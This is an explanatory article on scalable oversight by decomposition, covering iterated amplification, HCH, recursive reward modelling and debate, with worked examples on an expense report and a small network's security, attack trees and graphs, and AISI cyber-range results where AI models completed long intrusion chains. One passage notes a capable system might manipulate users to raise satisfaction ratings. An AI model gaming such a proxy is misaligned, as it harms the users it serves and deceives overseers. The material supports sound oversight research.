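# Splitting a complex evaluation into parts that one person can check

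## Why split an evaluation into parts, and what must be true for it to work?

Decomposition means dividing a task or question into smaller ones, often repeatedly, until each piece is simple. AI safety researchers have proposed it as one way to supervise AI systems on work that is too large for one person to judge, such as securing a big computer network. A supervisor breaks the question of whether the work is good into many small questions, gives each to a separate person (or to a model standing in for a person), and combines the answers into a verdict. The approach belongs to scalable oversight, the family of methods that aim to keep human supervision accurate on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, and Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, developed the approach around 2018.

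### Where a training signal comes from

A model in training needs labels, demonstrations or rewards that indicate how well it is doing. These are its training signal. Theoretical work usually assumes the signal is available, but in practice it has to come from somewhere, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) pointed out when it proposed iterated amplification.

An algorithm is the easiest source of a training signal. A program can count the score in a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order, millions of times without supervision. For most useful tasks, nobody can write such a program, so people supply the signal. They may demonstrate the task, for instance by labelling images or steering a robot by remote control, and the model learns to imitate them. Or they may judge what the model has done, and the model learns to produce work that people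 rate highly.

None of these sources works when a task is too large for one person. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the technical paper on the same proposal, calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives designing a city's transit system as one example. Nobody can write a program that scores the plan, because that would take a formula for a good transit system. No single planner can demonstrate the whole job. A judge who cannot consider the routes, the traffic data and the budget together can only report an impression, so the model learns what makes a good impression. Building the system to see how well it works would mean waiting ten years for each new data point, by the paper's estimate.

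People tend instead to pick a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. User satisfaction, another of the paper's examples, is a reasonable proxy for a product's long-term benefit. It stops being one when a capable system trains hard to maximise it, because manipulating users may raise the ratings faster than serving them.

### Code that nobody reads in full

In 2018 this was largely a worry about future systems. Since then, at least in programming, AI output has grown well past what one reviewer can read. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The port took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once at the peak. The merged change added slightly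 more than a million lines. One engineer would have had to read more than 60 lines a minute, day and night, to finish them in 11 days.

Sumner did not try to check every line himself. Two other copies of Claude did that, seeing only the proposed change and under instructions to assume it was wrong. He read a good deal of the code side by side with the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and confirmed that the tests were not being skipped. He also relied heavily on Bun's test suite, which has over a million individual checks. Nineteen known regressions (things that had worked before and now broke) still got through, and his team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary operation was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the feature worked in debug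 builds but failed in the released version.

The account is Sumner's own, and he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. A bigger reservation is that the port had an automatic test suite and an original to compare against, which a transit plan or a network's defences lack.

Broader studies show the same pattern, though less dramatically. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged.) The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without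 comment. Reverts and later fixes did not rise, so quality held up on those rather crude measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 224 organisations and found that changes with traces of AI authorship typically received human review less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors accounts for it.

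### An expense report in pieces

Suppose an employee returns from six months abroad with a 900-line expense report, and the finance office has to decide whether to pay it. "Is this report correct?" is the root question, the overall question that the evaluation has to answer. The head of the office splits it into whether the hotel costs, the travel costs and the meal costs are correct. The office splits each of these again, by month and then by line, until it reaches questions like "Does the receipt for 14 March show the 112 euros claimed on line 308?" A question like this is a leaf, a subtask that nobody splits further and that one person judges directly. The clerk who compares the receipt with the line is an evaluator, and doesn't need to know anything about the other 899 lines.

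The office still needs a recombination rule, which turns the verdicts on subtasks, here 900 ticks and crosses, into a verdict on the root question. The office might reject the whole report if any line fails, pay for the lines that pass and strike out the rest, or tolerate one bad line in a hundred and call the employee in for anything worse. The same 900 verdicts can lead to a different decision under each rule.

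### What has to be true

The 2018 proposal was a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions by combining a model's answers to easier ones, and the model then learns from the results. OpenAI stated two assumptions behind the method.

One condition is that a person who receives any piece of the task can identify clear smaller components within it. The finance office can do this with almost no effort because expense reports already come in lines. A network has no such ready-made division, so whoever splits it must think of attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A common worry is that people working on small pieces will lack context. Writing about Christiano's approach on LessWrong in 2019, Vaniver had the intuition that big thoughts need big contexts, though he thought experiments could help settle the question. If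 he is right, a person holding a fragment may not know what to ask about it. Christiano and colleagues sketched an answer. They hoped a person could split a question about a hundred-page design document without reading the document, by looking up small parts as needed until the remaining questions depend on isolated facts.

The other stated assumption is that a person can do very small instances of the task. OpenAI's example is telling whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and the clerk with the receipt is in much the same position. But in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute object that some subtasks are likely to stay fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear criteria and competent people may disagree about them. Deciding whether a dinner was a reasonable business expense is one such subtask. An example from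 alignment research is judging how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. They grant that splitting remains useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

Even if both assumptions hold, the verdict can be wrong, because the method also needs someone to recombine the answers soundly. This assumption is only implicit in OpenAI's post, in a phrase about "using the human to coordinate their assembly". Suppose one clerk confirms that the employee's dinner receipt matches its line, and another confirms that the daily meal allowance for the same date is at the right rate. Both clerks are correct, but the report charges the company twice for one dinner, and a rule that pays whenever every line passes will approve it. This could be considered a fault in the split, since a better one would have included a check for meals claimed under both headings.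 But a clerk who sees one line can't tell that a check is missing, and whoever applies the rule sees only that every line passed.

Combining the answers can also require decisions that no leaf covers. To compare two transit designs, Christiano and colleagues would collect separate answers on cost, usefulness and risk. Somebody must then decide how much money a shorter wait is worth. In their account, no outside measure of a good answer exists, so what counts as good depends on how a person chooses to combine the subanswers. That choice usually takes value judgements as well as facts.

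The technical paper is more open about this than the post. Its "key assumption" is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. The paper defends this by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals, and adds that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no office politics and don't need to work in parallel. The method needs only a small improvement, because the result is still a useful training signal if ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one.

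That seems a fair standard for training, where each round only has to improve on the last. It is too weak for a verdict, because a person deciding whether to rely on a network needs the answer to be right. A finance office that judges reports 10 per cent better than a lone clerk may still pay a fraudulent one. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern. They argue that recombining answers stops being straightforward when the answers are uncertain and share sources of error, yet existing protocols, including debate (in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge), mostly treat it as straightforward.

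Christiano and colleagues ran the original experiments on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They said the results give no evidence about whether humans can split interesting real-world tasks.

### Splitting the work, splitting the check, supervising the steps

Discussions of decomposition often run together three ideas that need separate evidence.

Ought began by splitting the work itself, in a research programme called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines this as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought (2018) wanted each piece to need so little context that people "who don't know the big picture" could supervise it. In the early experiments, participants divided a task, handed out the pieces, and combined the results into a solution. In the finance office, the equivalent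 would be a team of clerks each drafting a few lines of the expense report.

In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the checking of answers, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with a grammar exercise. Before, a participant might be asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and have to list them. After the change, the participant sees two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one.

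Ought's reasons for splitting the evaluation instead of the work were mostly practical. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, there is little point in splitting up the work of producing them, provided people can tell the good answers from the bad. Checking is often easier than doing, as with a finished Sudoku. Splitting the work had also turned out to require extremely large trees of subtasks for any task of interesting complexity. In training, a demonstration shows a model one acceptable way to do the job but not how bad a slightly different way would be, whereas an evaluation provides that information as a reward. Ought still expected deployed systems to use some mixture of the two kinds of splitting.

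Splitting a task and splitting an evaluation overlap, because judging is itself a task. Christiano and colleagues split the work of answering questions, but answering a question such as which of two transit designs is better is an evaluation. In their experiments the model copied the combined answers, but they suspected that many important applications would instead turn those answers into a reward for the model to maximise.

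Supervising reasoning steps differs from splitting an evaluation because it changes what the feedback is about. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes rewarding a model for each correct step of a mathematical argument instead of for the right final answer. One evaluator can do this, since a written solution to a maths problem is usually short enough for one person to read in full. Rewarding steps does not by itself help with work that is too long to read. Conversely, several clerks can split the checking of a finished expense report without knowing how the employee put it together. Where a program can check the answers, training still typically rewards only final outcomes. Kim, Wang and colleagues note in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) that this can raise accuracy at the expense of the reasoning.

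Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for judging AI systems by their reasoning when results arrive too late to learn from, as with forecasts over decades, or when a system could game the measure of success. For a long task, someone must first break the work into short tasks that are each meaningful on their own, which Ought regards as the fundamental problem to solve.

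## How would one split the question "Is this computer network secure?"

OpenAI's split into servers, routers and their interaction gives only the top level of the tree, and its suspicious log line gives only the bottom. Most of the work is between these levels, and a small invented network can show what it involves.

A veterinary practice has 20 devices on its network. Two are routers, which pass traffic between networks and can block some of it. One connects the practice to the internet and the other runs the waiting-room wifi. Four more are servers, for client records, online bookings, backups and shared files. The rest are twelve staff computers, a printer and a phone system.

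Nobody can answer the owner's question as it stands. Schneier (1999) pointed out in *Attack Trees* that "security" means little until somebody says from whom and for how long. So whoever splits the question first rewrites it: "Could somebody without a staff login read or change the client records over the network in the next year?" This wording leaves out dishonest employees and burglars who steal the server. That may be sensible, but none of the evaluators who check the parts can question it.

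### From root to leaves

With OpenAI's split at the top, the tree begins like this:

- Could an outsider reach the records through a server?
  - Through the records server (its updates, its accounts, its logs)?
  - Through the booking server?
  - Through the backup server, which holds a copy of every record?
  - Through the file server?
- Could an outsider reach them through a router?
  - Through the settings of the internet router?
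  - Through the settings of the waiting-room router?
- Could an outsider reach them through some combination of servers and routers, each of which looks fine alone?

This tree leaves out 14 of the 20 devices, because the staff computers, the printer and the phone system are neither servers nor routers. OpenAI was writing about a collection of servers and routers, so it had no reason to include them. But a reviewer who copied its split for the practice could answer every question in the tree correctly without ever looking at the receptionist's computer. The practice needs a fourth branch for the other devices, and further combinations to go with it.

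A few levels down, the questions become small enough for one person. Five of the leaves might reach their evaluators in this form:

- "Here are the security updates that the maker of the records server has released, and the updates installed on ours. Is any missing?"
- "Here are the nine accounts that can log in to the backup server, and the current staff list. Does every account belong to somebody on the list?"
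- "Here are rule 14 on the waiting-room router and the sentence of our policy that it should carry out. Does the rule allow anything that the sentence forbids?"
- "This log line records a login to the records server from the backup server at 03:12. Backups start at 03:00 and take half an hour. Is the line suspicious?"
- "The booking server passes customers' requests to the records server without checking them. The records server answers any request from an office machine. The internet router counts the booking server as an office machine. Could a customer read somebody else's records?"

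Checking the leaves about updates and accounts takes more patience than skill. The log line is harder to judge than it looks, because a login at three in the morning is alarming to anyone who doesn't know about the backups. Whoever wrote that leaf had to know that the backup schedule mattered and attach it.

The question about the booking server is also easy to answer, and the answer is yes. It was hard to write because it combines three facts, each from a different place. An evaluator who has only the router's settings, or only the records server's, has no reason to ask it.

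### How every device can pass while the records stay exposed

Suppose nobody writes that last leaf. One evaluator passes the records server because it follows its maker's guidance, which allows it to answer office machines freely as long as only staff use them. Another passes the booking server, whose designer relied on the records server to refuse improper requests. A third passes the internet router, which treats the booking server as an office machine. The practice's written policy calls for this because bookings have to appear in the animals' files. All three evaluators have answered correctly, but neither server refuses improper requests, so any customer can read any other customer's records.

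Checking the devices in pairs might not reveal the flaw either, because it depends on all three. The booking server and the records server would be safe together if the router kept the booking server outside the office network. The router and the records server would be safe together if nobody but staff could send requests from office machines.

The review went wrong because each pass depended on a condition that the evaluator's form didn't record. The records server, for example, is safe provided that office machines carry only requests from staff. One fix is to have evaluators write the condition next to the verdict, so that the coordinator can turn it into a new leaf and send it to whoever is checking the router. That would probably work here, but it works less well for conditions that seem too ordinary to mention, which an evaluator with a narrow view is most likely to leave out.

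### What security engineers already do

Engineers have been splitting questions like the owner's for decades, and their methods differ mainly in how they handle combinations.

The simplest way to split the question is to go through the network component by component. Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, and one of its best-known checklists is STRIDE. Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE* traces it to a paper that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published in an internal Microsoft journal in April 1999. The letters in STRIDE stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). For a network of 20 devices, asking about each threat to each device gives 120 short questions,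 and the checklist makes it hard to skip one by accident.

Threat modellers usually also draw the flows of data between components and ask the same questions about each flow, so the review covers pairs of devices that exchange data directly. At the veterinary practice, a reviewer who asked about disclosure in the flow from the booking server to the records server might well notice the problem. But nothing on the list prompts anyone to consider three devices together.

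An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal. In Schneier's best-known example, the root is opening a safe, and its children are the ways to do it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The root is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, which requires all its children, because the thief must listen in on the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the number.

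Evaluators then judge only the leaves, and fixed rules combine their verdicts into one for the root. If the verdicts are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any child is, and an AND node only when every child is. If the verdicts are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for 20,000 dollars. If paying that person more raised the bribe to 80,000 dollars, the cheapest attack would be a different one, costing 60,000 dollars.

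Schneier also saw an advantage in not having to understand everything. Once a specialist has worked out the tree for an email encryption program, other people can plug it into a larger tree and use only the value at its root. This approach, which comes from ordinary engineering practice, is very close to what Christiano and colleagues hoped to do with AI supervision.

An attack tree represents combinations with AND nodes. The flaw at the veterinary practice would be an AND node with three children, and the tree would handle it well, but only after somebody had added it. The rules for adding up costs also treat each leaf's value as fixed, although one successful step may make another cheaper. If two steps need the same tool, the sum includes its cost twice. Later authors have refined the idea a great deal. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer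 (2013) counted more than 30 methods that break complex scenarios into simple actions in this general way.

### Letting a program find the combinations

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines an attack graph as one that shows every path through a system that ends with the intruder reaching the goal. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, and *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* puts the practical limit for doing so at about a hundred nodes. In that 2002 paper, Sheyner and colleagues showed how to compute the graphs instead. They started from the fact that the scanning tools of the day reported the weaknesses of individual machines, while the security of a network also depends on how those weaknesses interact.

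The method has three steps. First, someone describes the network as a set of facts, such as which machines can connect to which, and what level of access the intruder has on each. Second, someone describes each elementary attack as a rule stating which facts must hold before the attack and which hold after it. Third, a model checker, a program that explores all the states a formal model can reach, works backwards from the forbidden outcome and keeps every state from which the intruder could reach it.

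This handles interactions better than the tree does, because nobody has to think of a combination in advance. The program joins two rules whenever the result of one satisfies the conditions of the other. Given the three facts about the booking server, the records server and the router, it would find the veterinary practice's problem even if nobody suspected it.

*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints the work with a small example: two machines behind a firewall, four elementary attacks, and a detector that watches traffic to and from the outside world. Using made-up detection rates, the program calculated that a skilled intruder would succeed unnoticed with a probability of 0.2. Adding a second detector on the target machine lowered that only to 0.16, while putting it on the link between the two machines lowered it to 0.025. A reviewer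 who checked each machine separately would have had no particular reason to look at that link.

The example also shows how quickly the work grows. The small network had 101 reachable states and took about five seconds to analyze. Adding two machines, four elementary attacks, several weaknesses and a more flexible firewall raised the number of reachable states about sixtyfold, to 6,190, and the running time to two hours. The model checking itself took only five minutes, and most of the delay came from a slow part of the researchers' own software. Because of that, and because the computer dated from around 2002, the growth in states is a more lasting result than the running time.

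Sheyner and colleagues prove that their graphs are "exhaustive" with respect to a model of the network. A sequence of attacks appears in the graph if and only if it breaks the security requirement in the network as somebody described it, using the attacks somebody listed. A cable missing from the description, or an attack nobody has thought of, is also missing from the graph. For completeness, they relied on a proposed library of attack descriptions, which they hoped would grow faster than the stock of known attacks.

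### How fast combinations multiply

The 20 devices at the practice make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Order also matters, because getting from the booking server to the records server is a different problem from the reverse, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 three-step chains through three different devices.

If an evaluator needs five minutes for each question, the totals come to this:

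| Devices in the chain | Ordered chains among 20 devices | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | under 2 |
| 2 | 380 | 32 |
| 3 | 6,840 | 570 |
| 4 | 116,280 | 9,690 |
| 5 | 1,860,480 | 155,040 |

The last row comes to about 75 years of 40-hour weeks, even though the network would fit in a few rooms. That total is based on one question per chain, but most devices can be misconfigured in more than one way. Rare mistakes by the evaluators also add up over this many answers.

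The task is smaller than these numbers suggest, because most chains are impossible. If each device can connect to only three others, at most 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 of the 6,840 three-step chains remain. Similarly, the model in Sheyner and colleagues' small example can represent 2 to the power of 91 states, but only 101 of them can occur. A reviewer with a good map of permitted connections can rule out nearly all the chains before asking any questions.

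A defender also doesn't have to examine each chain separately, since breaking one link stops every chain that runs through it. If the veterinary practice makes the records server check every request, every chain that ends with an unchecked request to that server fails, including those nobody had written down. Longstaff and Wing's reprint also develops this idea. Finding the smallest set of attacks whose prevention would stop the intruder is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all large cases, but it is easy to find a set that contains no unnecessary attacks.

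Both shortcuts depend on the reviewer being right about the layout. The map has to show every connection, and the link that the defender breaks has to lie on every route to the goal. At the practice, the link doesn't lie on every route, because the backup server has a copy of every record and an intruder can take the records from there without reaching the records server.

### A measured chain of 32 steps

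Actual intrusions usually involve chains longer than three. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test how far AI models get through a long chain. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones so that evaluators can score partial progress.

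In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

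The network was an easy target. It was small, nobody was defending it, the models started with access to it, they faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately included a route. The results are therefore weak evidence about well-defended companies, but they show that an attacker who explores one step at a time can find a chain far too long for anyone to find by listing combinations. A reviewer who wants to declare the network safe has to account for every chain, while an attacker needs only one that works and can abandon the others at the first obstacle.

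### Proving a flaw and proving its absence

The two possible answers to the owner's question therefore need very different evidence.

Showing that the network is insecure takes only one working route to the records. The three facts about the booking server make up such a route, and anybody can confirm each one without knowing the rest of the network. One bad leaf, such as a missing update on the printer, is usually not enough, because it settles the root question only if it is part of a complete route. Once somebody has a complete route, the remaining 19 branches or 1,900 leaves can't change the answer. An even simpler way to settle the question is for a tester with no login to retrieve a test record that the owner had stored on the server.

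The network is secure only if every route on the list fails and the list contains every route. An evaluator can check the listed routes one at a time, but no leaf can establish that the list is complete, because each leaf covers only something already on it. The coordinator could add the leaf "Are there any other routes?", but that is the root question again, excluding the routes already listed, and answering it takes somebody who can see the whole network.

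The rules of the attack tree make a missing attack easy to overlook. An OR node counts as impossible when all its children are impossible, so leaving a child out has the same effect on the calculation as examining it and judging it impossible. Schneier advised giving the tree to someone else to add any attacks they could think of, and repeating this over several months if necessary, but he conceded that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack."

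Failed attacks are also weaker evidence that a network is secure than they seem. The Last Ones was insecure by design, yet Mythos Preview failed to finish in 7 of its 10 attempts in April. At that success rate, if an owner paid for three independent attempts, all three would fail about a third of the time.

AISI's next published range, Zero Energy, is a better test of how much a clean review proves, because its builders tried to make it secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, reports that this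 review found no complete route to the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. An assessor with that review and those failed attacks might reasonably have called the network secure.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that two newer OpenAI models then solved the simulation in every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

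Part of the explanation is an interaction of the kind that OpenAI put in its own branch in 2018. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models' starting machine pass as one inside the network and reach internal servers it should not have been able to contact. Diario TI reports that AISI's own checks had missed the mistake. The models still had no passwords and had to work out the rest themselves. AISI plans to fix the error and test starting positions inside and outside the network separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

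The test had other limits. Nobody was watching for intruders, a standard Windows protection was off, the network had no real users or cloud services, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result still counts against a verdict of "secure" on this one network.

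Engineers can partly solve the problem of completeness by changing the network so that the list becomes short. If the practice's routers block every connection except the 15 that somebody has written down, an evaluator can check those 15 without having to imagine all the ways in which 20 devices might connect to one another. The list is complete as long as the routers really block everything else. That is a much narrower question than the owner's, and one person might be able to check it, but it is also where the builders of Zero Energy made their mistake.

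## How do verdicts on the parts become a verdict on the whole?

Splitting a question produces many small answers that have to be combined into one. Attack trees combine them with fixed arithmetic. In 2018, AI researchers published three procedures that combine them differently: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. The three differ mainly in who answers the small questions and how many of the answers a person sees.

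A very small question is enough to compare them. Suppose the veterinary practice receives an invoice for 384 doses of vaccine at 19 euros each, with a total of 7,296 euros, and the receptionist has to decide whether the total is right. For the sake of the example, she can only add, multiply single digits, and put zeros on the end of a number. The sum comes from Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, who use it to explain the first of the procedures. Continued down to steps that the receptionist can do, their split looks like this:

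- 384 × 19
  - 300 × 19
    - 300 × 10 = 3,000
    - 300 × 9 = 2,700
  - 84 × 19
    - 80 × 19
      - 80 × 10 = 800
      - 80 × 9 = 720
    - 4 × 19
      - 4 × 10 = 40
      - 4 × 9 = 36

The six leaves add up to 7,296, so the invoice is right. This case is unusually easy because everyone agrees that the recombination rule is addition.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a model to answer large questions when people can supply answers only to small ones. With the invoice, the loop would go as follows:

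1. People answer the smallest questions, such as 8 × 7 or 8 × 10, and the model learns to give the same answers.
2. A person takes a slightly larger question, 8 × 17, and splits it into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7. The current model answers both, and the person adds the answers to get 136.
3. The model trains on the pair "8 × 17, 136" and many others like it, until it can answer such questions directly.
4. The person moves on to larger questions, and the improved model answers the pieces.

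Evans and colleagues call the second step amplification, because a person with several copies of the model can do more than the model alone. They call the third step distillation, because it condenses the slow joint procedure into a single quick answer. After enough rounds, the receptionist asks the model for 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, receives 5,700 and 1,596, and adds them without ever seeing the levels below.

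Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel. At first the model answers randomly, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, which makes it slightly useful for slightly larger questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and generates the training data for the main model. The person and the main model together continue to answer questions a little better than the model alone, and the model keeps learning from them.

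Training uses the tree only to produce examples. The finished model may solve the problem in a completely different way, perhaps with shortcuts that treat it as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because solving the pieces independently is often much less efficient. It also means a supervisor who doubts one of the model's answers may have no tree to inspect.

Distillation can also fail. Evans and colleagues point out that a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even when trained on correct answers. No model can compress every exponentially large tree of questions into a single answer, though they note that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, gets impressive results from an imperfect compression of this kind. One remedy for hard questions is to keep splitting them after training, although this is slower.

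### What the 2018 experiments tested

The five tasks in the original experiments were small puzzles about data that the model had in full. The model had to apply a shuffle of 64 items many times, work out the value of a variable at the end of a chain of assignments, add up the table entries that matched a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, and find the root of the tree that a point belonged to.

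In the table puzzle, each string of six binary digits has the value −1, 0 or 1, and the task is to find the total over all strings that match a pattern such as 0??1?0, where a question mark stands for either digit. A hand-written program, standing in for the person, split this task in two by filling in the first question mark with a 0 and then with a 1. It asked the model for the total in each case and added the two answers. Once no question marks remained, the program looked up the value.

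Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The program acting as the expert supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting and combining, depending on the task, whereas supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers expect realistic tasks to require many more examples of splitting, but they think learning how to split a task will usually still take fewer resources than learning the whole task from labels.

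The experiments show that the loop can be stable when the splits are sound, even though a model that learns from its own answers might easily have drifted into nonsense. But the program's splits were sound by construction, and its queries about isolated facts always returned the correct answer. The experiments therefore didn't test what happens when an evaluator misjudges a leaf or a coordinator forgets a branch. All the combining was mechanical, so nobody had to weigh cost against risk. When the subanswers were inconsistent, the program returned a question mark, whereas a person with a deadline might answer anyway.

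The researchers also knew the true answers, so they could measure how well the method worked. Nobody could do that on the tasks they designed it for. OpenAI said that using an actual human as the source of the training signal "introduces complications" and that it had left this for later.

### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

Paul Christiano and colleagues write that, if everything goes well, the trained model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Christiano had already described such a team in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post he first published in January 2016.

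Christiano asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who can put questions to a machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

For the invoice, one receptionist would receive 384 × 19 and pass 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 to two copies of herself, who would each split their part again. The tree above has eleven questions, so it takes eleven receptionists, and each does nothing harder than a single-digit multiplication or an addition. Larger questions would need an impossible number of copies, which is why amplification trains a model to imitate the result.

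HCH is useful mainly as a standard. It separates two ways amplification can go wrong. The model may fail to match what the team would have said, or the team itself may be mistaken. More training might help with the mismatch, but it wouldn't help if the receptionist believed that 8 × 9 was 74, because every copy would share the error. Christiano called HCH his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment" but said it had plenty of problems. He saw a tension between safety and ability, since a more guarded Hugh would be more likely to keep to his own interests but would get less done.

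The definition is also circular. A reader called cousin_it commented under the post that the definition probably has many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh passed every question on unchanged and repeated whatever came back, any answer would fit the definition. A tree of fixed depth avoids this because the people at the bottom have to answer by themselves.

### Recursive reward modelling

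A model can learn from rewards instead of copying combined answers. A reward model, trained on a person's feedback, predicts those rewards so that the person doesn't have to rate every attempt. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed applying this method recursively to work that the person can't judge unaided, such as work on a corporate network.

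The user first trains a simple system, A₁, with her own feedback. A₁ helps her evaluate the work of a more capable system, A₂, for instance by summarising data or solving subproblems she gives it. She uses her feedback to train A₂, which helps her evaluate A₃, and so on. To train a system that writes novels, for example, she might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, all of which are easier than writing the novel.

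Now suppose the practice's supplier is training a system to write invoices, and the receptionist provides the feedback. She can't rate "7,296" at a glance, so two assistants help her. One reports that the total must end in 6, because 4 × 9 is 36, and the other that it should be a little under 400 × 20, which is 8,000. She combines the reports and rates the total highly. But 7,496 would have passed both checks, so training the system only on her ratings wouldn't favor the right total over that one.

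Leike and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that the split has to be exhaustive because the new system might optimise any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one system propose a split and another criticise it for what it leaves out, or correcting the split later using real-world results. Neither suggestion guarantees a complete list of parts, but both would make omissions easier to notice.

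The approach relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since judging whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. They expect evaluation to become easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. For the practice's network, an explanation would help much more with the answer "insecure" than with "secure", since only an explanation of "secure" has to cover every route.

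As the systems improve, the user leaves more of the detail to them and gives coarser feedback. Leike and colleagues consider it an important open question whether small mistakes by the assistants grow into larger ones at higher levels. They regard the method as a version of iterated amplification that learns from rewards instead of imitation.

### Debate

In debate, an opponent decides which part of the question a person will check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with five rules:

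1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. Only one of them can win, so each tries to maximise its own chance.

Suppose Alice says the invoice should come to 7,296 euros, and Bob says 7,396. Alice splits her total into 5,700 for 300 × 19 and 1,596 for 84 × 19. Bob accepts the second figure but says the first should be 5,800. Alice then splits her 5,700 into 3,000 for 300 × 10 and 2,700 for 300 × 9. Bob says 300 × 9 is 2,800. The receptionist knows that 3 × 9 is 27, so Alice wins after the receptionist has judged one leaf out of six.

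If Alice had been the one claiming 7,396, she would have had to put the extra hundred somewhere in the tree, and Bob could have followed it down to a sum that the receptionist could do. The general hope, which Irving and colleagues state as a claim, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Only experiments can settle whether this holds for a particular judge and subject.

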